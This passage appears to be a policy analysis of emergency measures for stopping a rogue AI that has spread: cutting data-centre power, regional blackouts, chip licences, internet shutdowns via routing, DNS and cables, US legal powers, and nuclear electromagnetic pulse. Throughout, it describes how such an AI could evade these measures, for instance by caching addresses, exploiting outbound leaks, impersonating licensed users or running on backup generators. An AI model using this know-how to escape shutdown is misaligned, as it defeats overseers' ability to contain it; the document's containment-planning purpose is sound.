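Texas could probably turn this law into an AI kill switch with a fairly short amendment. The amendment would have to allow disconnection because of what the computers are doing, which no clause currently does. It would also have to ban backup power during an AI emergency, which would be harder to enforce because the generators belong to the data centre. Large customers must already tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass this on to ERCOT, so the authorities should know which of the newer sites could keep running without the grid.

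Data-centre owners would object to a sudden cut. Kavulla argued that the paid scheme should not work by "calling it with no notice", because the largest sites contain sensitive equipment worth billions of dollars. An AI emergency might require a cut without notice, because a warning to the site could also reach the AI.

### When data centres leave the grid all at once

Cutting off many data centres at once can endanger the grid. Power stations must generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal level (60 cycles a second in North America). The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large swings in either can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

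Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had a mild case of sudden demand loss on July 10, 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment at both ends tried three times to restore the line, resulting in six brief faults in 82 seconds. Each time, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

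NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not the utilities, had disconnected the lost load by switching the sites to backup power. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, because many sites had controls that count disturbances and typically switch the whole site to backup after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. These sites were off the grid for hours.

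The grid coped well. The frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage reached 7% above normal before operators brought it down. But NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for large power stations suddenly disconnecting, not so many customers.

A larger disturbance followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that a single line failure caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

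The second wave shows that disconnecting some data centres in an AI shutdown can unintentionally push others off the grid. Operators could reduce that danger by disconnecting sites in stages while turning down power stations, but they would need warning, and staging takes time. They would also have to reconnect the sites gradually. NERC cautions that a large block of demand returning all at once could cause further problems.

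Both events are also good evidence that cutting grid power alone is a poor way to stop an AI. Data centres drawing thousands of megawatts lost their normal supply or switched away from it, and their protection systems kept the computers on, as designed.

New rules should make it rarer for data centres to disconnect from the grid by accident. Since August 1, 2026, Texas has required large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of national standards by the end of the year, and PJM expects a similar requirement in 2027. Savalia reports that NERC's draft criteria would register sites with a connected load of 20 MW or more that meet certain other conditions. Such a register could help responders find large data centres quickly, but it would help much less in finding a stolen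 copy of an AI model running in a small facility.

### Blacking out a region

If a rogue AI had spread to machines that nobody could list, responders might cut the electricity to everyone in an area, a last resort that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggested studying. Nobody has tried this against an AI, but the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly a region can lose power and how much work it takes to restore it.

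The collapse was an accident. A panel of 49 experts traced it to several interacting causes, including poor voltage control and power stations that disconnected as the voltage rose, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. All of mainland Spain and Portugal went dark at 12:33. The collapse took 90 seconds, according to the title of Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*. *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025) cites the Spanish prime minister's figure of 15,000 MW lost within five seconds and reports that the blackout affected about 60 million people.

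The blackout hardly affected the rest of Europe, apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of south-west France. This illustrates a weakness of regional blackouts as a weapon against AI, since even one covering two whole countries would leave any copy of the AI in a third country running.

Operators have to restart a dead grid in stages, a process called a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with a few that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a small generator of their own. Each one energises a nearby stretch of line and supplies a little demand, which operators increase in small steps because too much at once would slow the generator and trip it. The growing island of working grid then provides the power to start larger stations. When two islands meet,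 operators match the frequency and timing of their currents before joining them.

Spain and Portugal had several advantages in restoring power. Linnert and colleagues report that operators used hydroelectric and gas plants and could also draw power through the links to France and Morocco. Even so, Power Peak Digest recounts that some first attempts at a black start failed and certain lines tripped repeatedly. Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse. Portugal's transmission network was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned slightly earlier, after around 17 hours.

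Restarting the grid after an intentional blackout could be easier in one respect, because operators could prepare the black-start plants before cutting the power. But a blackout across all of Europe would leave Spain without a working French grid to restart from. Restarting would also take much longer if a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse caused the blackout, because the pulse could damage the equipment needed for a restart. Digital Substation notes that the expert panel's final report calls for black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to certain control and protection systems. These tests would be worthwhile even if nobody ever cut the power deliberately.

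Operators would also have to communicate without trusting their computers. ERCOT's control room still relies mainly on telephone hotlines, and Hartmann and Badri warn that the number of calls in an emergency can overwhelm its staff. ERCOT plans to put a messaging system into regular use in 2027. Messages should be quicker and easier to track, but the hotlines would be worth keeping for emergencies in which an AI might read or forge the messages.

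In an AI blackout, checking computers would probably take longer than restarting the grid. Gruetzemacher argues that responders have to remove the threat before they relax containment, but they cannot scan a computer that is switched off. They would probably have to restore power district by district with the network still disconnected, and check machines as they came on. Nobody knows how long that would take for the computers of 60 million people, many of whom might not want theirs checked.

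### What would fail first

A blackout would stop different copies of a rogue AI at very different times. Desktop computers and home routers would lose power at once, and most laptops would last a few hours. The best argument for a blackout is that it would quickly shrink a botnet of household machines, which are the ones responders are least able to find. But large data centres would switch to their generators and might run for days.

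Many people would be in danger before then. Hospitals usually have generators, but a patient at home on a ventilator or an oxygen machine may have only a battery. Water systems need electricity for pumping and treatment, and mobile phone masts stop working when their batteries run out. In May 2026 Texas adopted rules for a scheme to help pay for backup power at hospitals, nursing homes, emergency response centres and water utilities (PUCT, *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program*, 2026). The scheme suggests that not all of these places are already well protected.

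If responders blacked out a region and did nothing else, the household copies would probably fail first, then some of the services that keep people alive, and the best-protected data centres last. Responders could get a better result by shutting down the data centres on site before cutting grid power. They could also control diesel deliveries, sending fuel to hospitals and water plants but not to data centres. These deliveries would have to be planned in advance, because fuel depots need electricity to run their pumps.

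Gruetzemacher divides responses to a loss of control into three classes of severity and puts shutting down the power supply in the highest. He accepts it only to prevent an existential catastrophe, and warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment "for billions". He puts shutting down networks and denying the AI computing hardware one class lower. He also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can survive it, which would make backup generators at places such as nursing homes a small part of the preparation.

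### Chip licences

The operating licence for AI chips that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 could avoid much of this harm. A licensing authority might renew each chip's licence with a digitally signed message that the chip could check, and could shut a system down by letting its licences expire. Batteries and diesel generators would not keep the AI running, and nearby hospitals would keep their electricity. Responders would not have to find the chips, as long as nobody else could renew the licences.

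How quickly the chips would stop depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences ran for 30 days, a chip renewed the day before the authorities decided to stop it could run for another 29. If they ran for one minute, as in Mark Nitzberg's version, the shutdown would be almost immediate, but any network failure longer than a minute would stop every chip it affected. Those could include chips that hospitals or the people fighting the rogue AI depended on. Different licences for different uses might help, though an AI could then try to get a hospital's licence by posing as one.

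Nobody has yet put a complete system of this kind into general use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls built into chips as low in technological readiness, their grade for technologies without working prototypes. Axios reported that versions of the technology already exist, but it may have been describing something different. Many chips can already check a digital signature before running software, but a licensing system would also need a trustworthy authority, secure keys and a way to stop owners from tampering with chips they hold for years.

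Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has opposed building kill switches into them. It argued in 2025 that they would create a single weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could turn off, but the objection is still serious. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could renew licences for a rogue AI, and anyone who blocked renewals could stop a large share of the world's AI computing. Designers could reduce the risk by dividing the key among several institutions, but this would make renewals slower and more complicated.

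If only American chips had licences, a rogue AI could run on chips from other countries. Even if every country promised to add licences, each government would want to check that the others had done so. Barnett and colleagues also gave a low rating to methods of verifying that new chips contain the agreed controls.

Licences would take years to matter, because most chips already in use would not have this control. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, including kill switches for the chips, as technologically ready now. These controls could cover existing hardware, but only in buildings that the authorities know about and can enter.

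## Shutting down the internet

Cutting network connections could keep a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines or coordinating its existing copies, and unlike a blackout, it would leave the power on for ventilators and water pumps. It would also stop an agent whose program ran on a hijacked laptop and called a model hosted elsewhere. But a copy with its model, processors and program in one building could keep running, and would still control any machinery connected to it there.

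Governments have cut off whole countries many times. Nobody has deliberately cut off the whole world, and the internet's design makes that very difficult.

### RAND's study of a global shutdown

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cut-off "almost impossible", examined three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): damaging electronics with the pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he explains that he did the study because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

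He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. That ruled out non-technical measures, such as deterring the AI or bargaining with it, and cutting power to particular data centres. He also assumed a situation in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have concluded that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. Such an AI might be built into important systems and able to survive without people to maintain its hardware. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less capable than such an AI.

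Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes it all the more important to prevent such a crisis. Vermeer also concluded that governments and companies should plan and coordinate in advance, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably not enough.

The first conclusion follows partly from the study's scope. Many of the obstacles Vermeer describes arise when one government tries to control companies in other countries within hours, and an agreement made in advance would remove some of them. He accepts this, and suggests that prepared local, regional and national responses could work better than a single global action. The paper is a preliminary analysis by one author, without simulations or trials. Its peer reviewers included Ross Gruetzemacher, whose work on incident management also recommends planning ahead,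 so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

### Withdrawing the routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Their operators include broadband companies, universities and large firms such as Google. Each network has blocks of numeric addresses and uses a common set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks it can reach.

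Suppose a university in Brazil announces its block of addresses to its internet provider. The provider tells neighbouring networks that it has a path to the university, they tell their neighbours, and eventually a router in Japan has a record of where to forward messages for that block. If the provider withdraws the announcement, the withdrawal spreads in the same way and each router looks for another path. A router that finds none discards the messages, even though all the cables are still connected.

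A few very large networks, known as Tier 1 providers, connect the rest of this system. They own equipment in many countries and can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with each other without charge. Vermeer thinks that if they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Smaller networks that are directly linked could still exchange traffic, but most pairs of networks have no direct link.

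Withdrawing the routes of one Tier 1 provider would achieve much less. In August 2020 a faulty rule disrupted routing for about five hours at CenturyLink, one of the largest Tier 1 providers. Its routers also kept advertising paths that its customers were trying to withdraw, which made it harder for them to route around the failure. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, estimated at the time that global traffic fell by 3.5%. Other providers carried most of the remaining traffic, as they are meant to when one fails.

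A global shutdown would therefore need nearly all the Tier 1 providers to act together. No official list of them exists, but rankings of networks by number of customers would identify the main ones. Several are based outside the United States, including Arelion in Sweden, NTT in Japan and Tata Communications in India, so the US government could not simply order them to act. If a few providers refused, some paths would stay open. Monitoring systems might also misclassify the shutdown as an accident or an attack and automatically reverse it.

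BGPsec, a newer and more secure version of the protocol, could offer a shortcut. It requires networks to sign their announcements with digital keys, whose certificates depend on five regional registries. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni et al., 2017) describes how someone who controlled a registry's keys could revoke a network's certificate, so that other networks would reject its routes. But the paper assumes that every network uses BGPsec and cannot go back to the old version. In a 2022 survey of network operators interested in routing security, cited by Vermeer, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec. Rothenberger and colleagues regard the shortcut as a weakness, because a hostile government could use it too. The signing keys for chip licences have the same weakness.

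Vermeer's main concern is that a capable AI might get around the withdrawn routes by setting up new paths through smaller networks and private links. To do this, the AI would need to control routers. A hundred thousand hijacked laptops could not restore the connection between two broadband companies, because a laptop can only send its messages to its own provider. The concern is therefore most serious if the AI has already broken into the companies that run the networks.

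### Disabling domain names

People reach websites by name, but routers use numeric addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. To find a site ending in .com, a computer called a resolver queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, then queries one of those about the site. Without the root servers, a resolver with no stored DNS records could not find the .com servers.

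Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers. Each "server" is really an address shared by many machines, and there are nearly 2,000 machines in all. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and three of these are part of the federal government: NASA, the Defense Department and the Army. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore considers the root servers a more practical target than routing.

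Little would happen at first if all 13 root servers went down. Resolvers store the answers they receive, so one that had recently looked up .com would not need to query a root server again until its copy expired. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Some network administrators also keep a copy of the whole root file, which is a few megabytes and free to download, and they could use it for longer.

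Sending out false or invalid answers would work faster than switching off the servers. DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de addresses, did this by accident on 5 May 2026, when a routine change of security keys produced invalid signatures. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that resolvers around the world that checked the signatures rejected every request for a .de site until DENIC fixed the problem that night. Resolvers that did not check them would have been unaffected. Doing the same to the whole internet would mean misusing the root key. Rothenberger and colleagues found that the emergency procedure for replacing that key could take up to 48 hours, so people who triggered such a shutdown could not quickly undo a mistake.

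An AI could avoid all of this by saving the numeric addresses it needs in advance. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", since software doesn't need memorable names. A typical commercial agent looks up its model and tools by name, so the loss of DNS would probably stop many ordinary malfunctioning agents. But against the AI that Vermeer has in mind, it would mostly hurt the people responding, who would lose their email and websites. Disabling DNS is probably the least useful kind of global shutdown, though it may be the easiest to carry out.

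### Cutting cables and exchanges

Physical disconnection is harder for an AI to get around, because it can't send data through an unplugged cable. But there are many cables to disconnect. Networks exchange traffic at buildings called internet exchange points. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 active exchanges and another of more than 1,000 with at least two networks connected. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of the internet traffic between continents.

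Traffic is concentrated, however. Vermeer writes that exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share. He estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges, together with important groups of submarine cables, could disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The estimate is rough, and one figure behind it, that 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, dates from 2016. Large companies also connect their networks through private links, including submarine cables, that bypass the public exchanges.

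Traffic volume is a poor measure of what an AI could still do, since much of the internet's traffic is video. If a model's weights fill a one-terabyte file, copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about nine days at 10 megabits a second. Sending a page of instructions to an existing copy takes a fraction of a second at either speed. Cutting the main exchanges and cables could therefore slow the spread of large models considerably, but it would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating through whatever satellite and land links remained.

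Vermeer thinks that completely disconnecting the internet in time is physically impossible. Unplugging the exchanges alone would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every country would have to agree. Governments could blow up the buildings or cut their electricity, but there are probably too many to destroy without international cooperation, and many have backup power. Destroying submarine cables would leave the world without them long after the emergency, because repairs need specialised ships and can take weeks.

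Places with few connections are far easier to cut off. In June 2026, a break in a single fibre-optic cable near Saint Lucia affected one large provider and reduced the country's traffic by about 60% for most of a day, according to Ohlsen.

### Egypt, Facebook and Iran

Three real shutdowns give a better idea of what happens in practice. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) measured Egypt's in 2011, and Cloudflare (2026) tracked Iran's this year. The cost of Egypt's shutdown is an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). Iran's comes from a member of the country's Chamber of Commerce, quoted in Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The cost for Facebook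 is six hours of its average revenue in 2021.

| | Egypt, January 2011 | Facebook, October 2021 | Iran, February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Providers withdrew their routes on government orders | The company disconnected its own data centres by accident | The government filtered traffic but left most routes in place |
| Traffic lost | About 94%, judging by replies to test messages | Practically all traffic to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | More than 99% of international traffic |
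| Duration | 5.5 days | About 6 hours | 88 days |
| Leaks | The stock exchange and two banks for four days; outgoing messages from some computers | None of note | Approved users, satellite terminals and a 40-minute lapse |
| Cost | $18 million a day, about $90 million in all | About $80 million in revenue | $30–40 million a day, with indirect losses perhaps twice as large |

Egypt's shutdown began at 22:12 GMT on 27 January, and within 20 minutes about 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible address blocks had disappeared from the world's routing tables. Dainotti and colleagues attribute the success to the small number of parties involved, all under state control, and not to any new technique. The shutdown was easy because every submarine cable's traffic passed through one building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telecoms company controlled; the United States has no equivalent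 building.

Withdrawing the routes did not stop all outgoing traffic, a gap that would matter a lot against an AI. Dainotti and colleagues found that some computers infected with the Conficker worm kept sending messages out of Egypt after their routes had disappeared. Networks abroad could no longer reach those computers, but nobody was filtering what they sent. A rogue AI could have used the same gap to send out stolen data or orders, though it would not have received replies. To close the gap, providers would have to block outgoing traffic as well as withdraw the routes.

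Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began with a maintenance command meant to check the capacity of its internal network. A bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook's domain name servers were designed to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centres, because this would suggest a faulty connection. The servers withdrew their routes, and computers elsewhere could no longer find Facebook.

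The engineers then found that the tools they would normally use to fix such a problem depended on the broken network. Facebook had to send people to its data centres, where they needed time to get in and more time to access the routers, which were designed to be hard to tamper with even in person. The engineers also brought services back gradually, because electricity use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual sites and a sudden surge could have caused new failures. Facebook had rehearsed large outages, but never the loss of its whole internal network. Anyone planning to shut down the internet would need keys, passwords and instructions that work without it.

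Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026, on 8 January during mass protests and on 28 February within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes. The second shutdown took hours, even though the government had firm control of the networks. Doug Madory of the monitoring firm Kentik found that most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC, but some of the rest did not stop until 11:47. A program that doubled its copies every hour would have multiplied about 25-fold in that time.

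Iran's method was more selective than Egypt's. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, explains that Iran kept announcing routes for most of its addresses, so the country stayed technically connected while filters blocked nearly everyone in it. The government could let approved users through. Officials had special SIM cards with open access, and mobile companies later sold a similar service, "Internet Pro", to selected customers. Iranians also still had access to a heavily censored national network, so infected computers inside the country could have kept communicating with each other.

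The exceptions multiplied as the shutdown went on. Madory (2026), in *Iran’s Internet Blackout*, found in April that approved traffic had been growing steadily for about a month and was orders of magnitude larger than in January. Some approved users shared their access with others, which led to a crackdown. On 12 March the filter apparently failed at a major provider for 40 minutes. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that volunteers with Starlink terminals connected thousands of people during the January shutdown. All of these people were acting openly or at some personal risk, and an AI with stolen credentials might have got online more easily.

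Even a tiny amount of traffic can carry important transactions. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level to over 75% while Iran's traffic was still below 1%. The data do not show who made the payments, but they suggest that an AI might still be able to pay for computers or human help during a shutdown that looked nearly complete.

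Iran justified the shutdown as protection against spying and cyberattacks. Its communications minister later said that about 500 communications sites were attacked during the war. Filterwatch, a project that follows Iranian internet policy, asks in *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) how that could happen if the shutdown was protecting the sites. Some of the attacks may have been air strikes, so this is weak evidence about cybersecurity, but there is also little evidence that the shutdown helped.

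The costs were high and fell on ordinary people. At $30–40 million a day, direct losses over 88 days come to $2.6–3.5 billion. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. In a survey published by the government, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to their business or income, and only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions.

A shutdown in a richer country would cost much more. The OECD's estimate for Egypt assumed that the blocked services made up 3% to 4% of the economy. The same share of the American economy, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, would be about $2.5–3.3 billion a day. The actual cost would probably be higher, because far more of the economy depends on the internet now than in 2011, including card payments, hospital records and the control of power stations. For the same reason, Vermeer expects any shutdown without preparation to cause severe harm to human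 well-being in addition to the economic losses.

### Legal authority in the United States

The main American law on the subject is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president take over or close communications facilities. The power over radio requires a proclamation of war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. The power over wires, which Congress added weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, requires a state or threat of war involving the United States. It expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner. The government must compensate the owners of any facilities it takes over.

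Lawyers disagree about whether section 706 covers the internet, which did not exist when Congress wrote the law. The Act's definition of wire communication, on a natural reading, includes fibre-optic cables, but no court has settled the question. It is also unclear whether a rogue AI counts as a threat of war if no country is behind it. If it does not, the president might be able to close mobile phone masts and satellite ground stations but not the cables that carry most of the traffic. Section 706 also applies only within American jurisdiction, so it would not help with the foreign providers whose cooperation a global shutdown needs.

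In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that became known as the "internet kill switch" bill. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on the operators of critical infrastructure for 30 days at a time. The sponsors argued that section 706 already gave the president sweeping power, and that their bill would in practice replace it with a narrower power, since the measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. Civil liberties groups replied that the bill did not define clearly enough what the government could order or whom it could order. Lieberman made the bill harder to defend by saying on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed the same ability.

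Egypt's shutdown made the idea even less popular. When the senators reintroduced the bill in February 2011, they added a clause under which no federal official would have authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. The second would have reassured people worried about censorship, but it would also have ruled out a national shutdown in an AI emergency. In 2020 Senators Rand Paul, Gary Peters and Ron Wyden proposed removing the powers in section 706 that might allow a shutdown, but their proposal also failed.

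For mobile networks, the government has a more practical plan, Standard Operating Procedure 303. It sets out how officials would have carriers cut off service in an area, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone, and later restore it. Much of the text is secret. No comparable public procedure exists for the wider internet, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not create one, because its orders would go to AI companies, not to the firms that run the networks.

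Iran's experience suggests that the law should also specify who can end a shutdown. A new presidential committee voted 9 to 2 on 25 May to restore access. The next day, as traffic was starting to return, an administrative court suspended the committee's authority. Filterwatch reports that reconnection went ahead anyway, while a legal expert argued on state television that only the Supreme Leader could approve it. In an AI emergency, a dispute like this could keep hospitals offline after the danger had passed, or lead to infected machines being reconnected too early.

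### Cutting off one network or country

Cutting off a single network is much more realistic than shutting down the internet. In November 2008, two internet providers stopped carrying traffic for McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately. A few days later, McColo came back online for several hours through a backup provider, and at least one botnet's operators used the time to move their controls to servers abroad. Responders to a rogue AI would need to identify all of a network's connections before cutting it off, then keep them closed.

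Whole countries can also cut themselves off, and Ohlsen notes that Sudan and Iraq do so regularly. Sudan shut down its internet ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent cheating in school exams. Iraq did the same three times in June for about 90 minutes. These governments can turn the internet off and on on schedule because they control a small number of providers and have had practice.

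Shutting down the internet would be harder in the United States. Vermeer suggests that the government might isolate the country from the rest of the world by making every American Tier 1 provider withdraw its routes. It would also have to deal with foreign providers' equipment on American soil, private links, satellites and the land cables to Canada and Mexico. Even then, an AI could still spread inside the country unless the authorities also separated American networks from each other, which would do much more damage.

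National isolation is most useful early, when an AI has a foothold in one country and other governments want to keep it out, or when responders know that every copy is in the same place. It becomes less useful once there are copies on both sides of the border, because the isolated country would still have to fight the copies at home and would have cut itself off from foreign help.

Iran's method of approving particular users could make isolation less harmful by keeping hospitals, power companies and emergency services connected. Officials would have to draw up the list of approved users in advance and check that their machines were clean, since an AI on one of them would have an open connection. They would also have to resist adding to the list as businesses complained. Organisations not on the list could prepare too, for instance by keeping patient records where doctors can read them offline.

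Vermeer points out that the network measures would only contain or hinder the AI, and that people would have to coordinate its eradication without the internet. This would be a serious handicap, because security companies normally distribute software updates and instructions for finding malicious programs over the internet. Responders could deliver these by hand, which would be slow, or open connections to a few trusted update servers, which the AI might try to take over.

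They would also need a reliable way to tell how closed the network was. The Associated Press reported that when Iran began to reconnect in May, the monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at around 40%. NetBlocks measured whether devices could connect, and Kentik measured how much data they transferred. Neither measurement would show whether a short message had passed from one copy of an AI to another.

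Reconnecting can be very quick once someone decides to end a shutdown. On the morning of 2 February 2011, more than 2,500 of Egypt's address blocks returned to the world's routing tables within 27 minutes, according to Dainotti and colleagues. If responders missed a copy of a rogue AI during a shutdown, that copy could start spreading again just as quickly.

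## Electromagnetic pulse, attacks on data centres and the risk of war

Cutting network connections leaves every copy of a rogue AI intact on its hardware. A government could try to destroy the hardware instead, over a wide area with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion or one data centre at a time with sabotage or missiles. Much of the hardware would be in other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons, so attacking it could start a war as dangerous as the AI.

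### How a nuclear explosion produces a pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes more than about 30 km up produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics and power lines far below. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, explain how it forms. About a thousandth of the weapon's energy leaves as gamma rays. Between about 40 and 20 km above the ground, most of the gamma rays travelling down hit air molecules and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a radio wave. The wave and the gamma rays travel down together at the speed of light, so each layer of air strengthens the wave as it passes. People on the ground would receive the pulse but no blast or nuclear radiation.

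The fast part of the pulse, E1, peaks within a few nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond. It induces high voltages in cables and circuits, so it is the part that can directly destroy computers. A weaker middle part, E2, has effects similar to lightning. The explosion and its rising debris produce the slow part, E3, by disturbing the Earth's magnetic field. E3 is much weaker than E1 but lasts far longer, and it drives currents through long conductors such as transmission lines. Savage and colleagues think E3 could be as disastrous for the grid as E1, and in some cases worse.

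The strength of E1 depends more on the weapon's design, the height of the burst and the direction of Earth's magnetic field than on the size of the bomb. A bigger bomb therefore does not necessarily produce a stronger pulse. The strength of the pulse also varies a lot from place to place. In one example, a burst at a height of 75 km, the average field across the exposed area was about a tenth of the maximum.

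### What Starfish Prime did in Hawaii

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test named Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, some street lights went out, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, and a microwave telecommunications system failed.

The street lights became the most widely quoted example of damage from a pulse, and Vittitoe (1989) investigated them for Sandia National Laboratories in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* About 30 strings of lights failed on Oahu, roughly 1% of its lights, whereas a severe storm typically caused about four failures. The bulbs survived, but the pulse burned through fuse-like discs connected to the transformers. Repair crews could file the discs clean and put them back. Vittitoe calculated that the voltage was only just high enough to burn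 through the discs, which fits with most of the strings surviving.

Starfish Prime is good evidence that a pulse can cause damage a long way from the explosion, but a poor guide to what would happen to a modern city directly underneath. Soviet tests over land the same year caused more serious damage, including to a buried communications line more than 600 km away, insulators on power lines, and diesel generators. Data centres rely on diesel generators in a blackout. Savage and colleagues expect modern electronics to be more vulnerable than the valves and heavy relays of 1962. But they reject the popular idea that every device would fail, and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop.

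### How many explosions it would take

Vermeer, who considered HEMP as one of the last resorts against a rogue AI, assumes a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. A field that strong would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to 5,000 volts per metre and the voltage in the same wire to 50 volts. Longer cables would pick up higher voltages.

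The pulse reaches everywhere within sight of the explosion. For a burst at an altitude of 75 km, that is a radius of about 970 km, or roughly 3 million square kilometres. But Vermeer estimates, from a chart in Savage and colleagues' study, that the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Dividing the area to be covered by that figure gives the number of explosions needed.

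| Area to cover | Size (square km) | Explosions at 100,000 square km each |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 8 million | 80 (Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100) |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

These figures assume that the areas of strong field fit together without gaps or overlaps. The areas are actually curved patches, so complete coverage would take more explosions. It would take fewer if a weaker field did enough damage. One explosion at 400 km would be in line of sight of most of the contiguous United States, but its field would be weaker, and most of the danger would probably be to the grid. This wide reach is partly why people often claim that a single bomb could black out the country.

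### Vermeer's four assumptions

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable weapon against a rogue AI only if four assumptions all held.

The pulse would have to damage enough of the electronics that the AI relies on. Experts disagree about whether it would, even for the grid, which they have studied most. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a pulse could substantially disrupt transmission but is unlikely to cause long, nationwide blackouts by damaging critical substation equipment. EPRI is a research institute that works with the power industry. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF, 2019) objected that EPRI had placed its hypothetical explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields, and disputed the suggestion that only megaton-class weapons could cause serious effects. Vermeer thinks that nobody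 could settle the question without setting off a weapon. Large data centres are probably among the harder targets to damage, because their buildings provide shielding. A backup drive in a metal cabinet, with no cables attached, would be even harder to damage, so even a very destructive pulse might not eradicate the AI.

The United States would also need enough suitable weapons. It has several thousand nuclear warheads, so 150 is possible, but most are designed to explode on or near a target on the ground. Each explosion ionises the upper atmosphere, which must recover before another can produce a full pulse. Vermeer does not know how long recovery would take. If it took more than a few minutes, an AI that survived the first explosion might have time to move to places that had not been hit.

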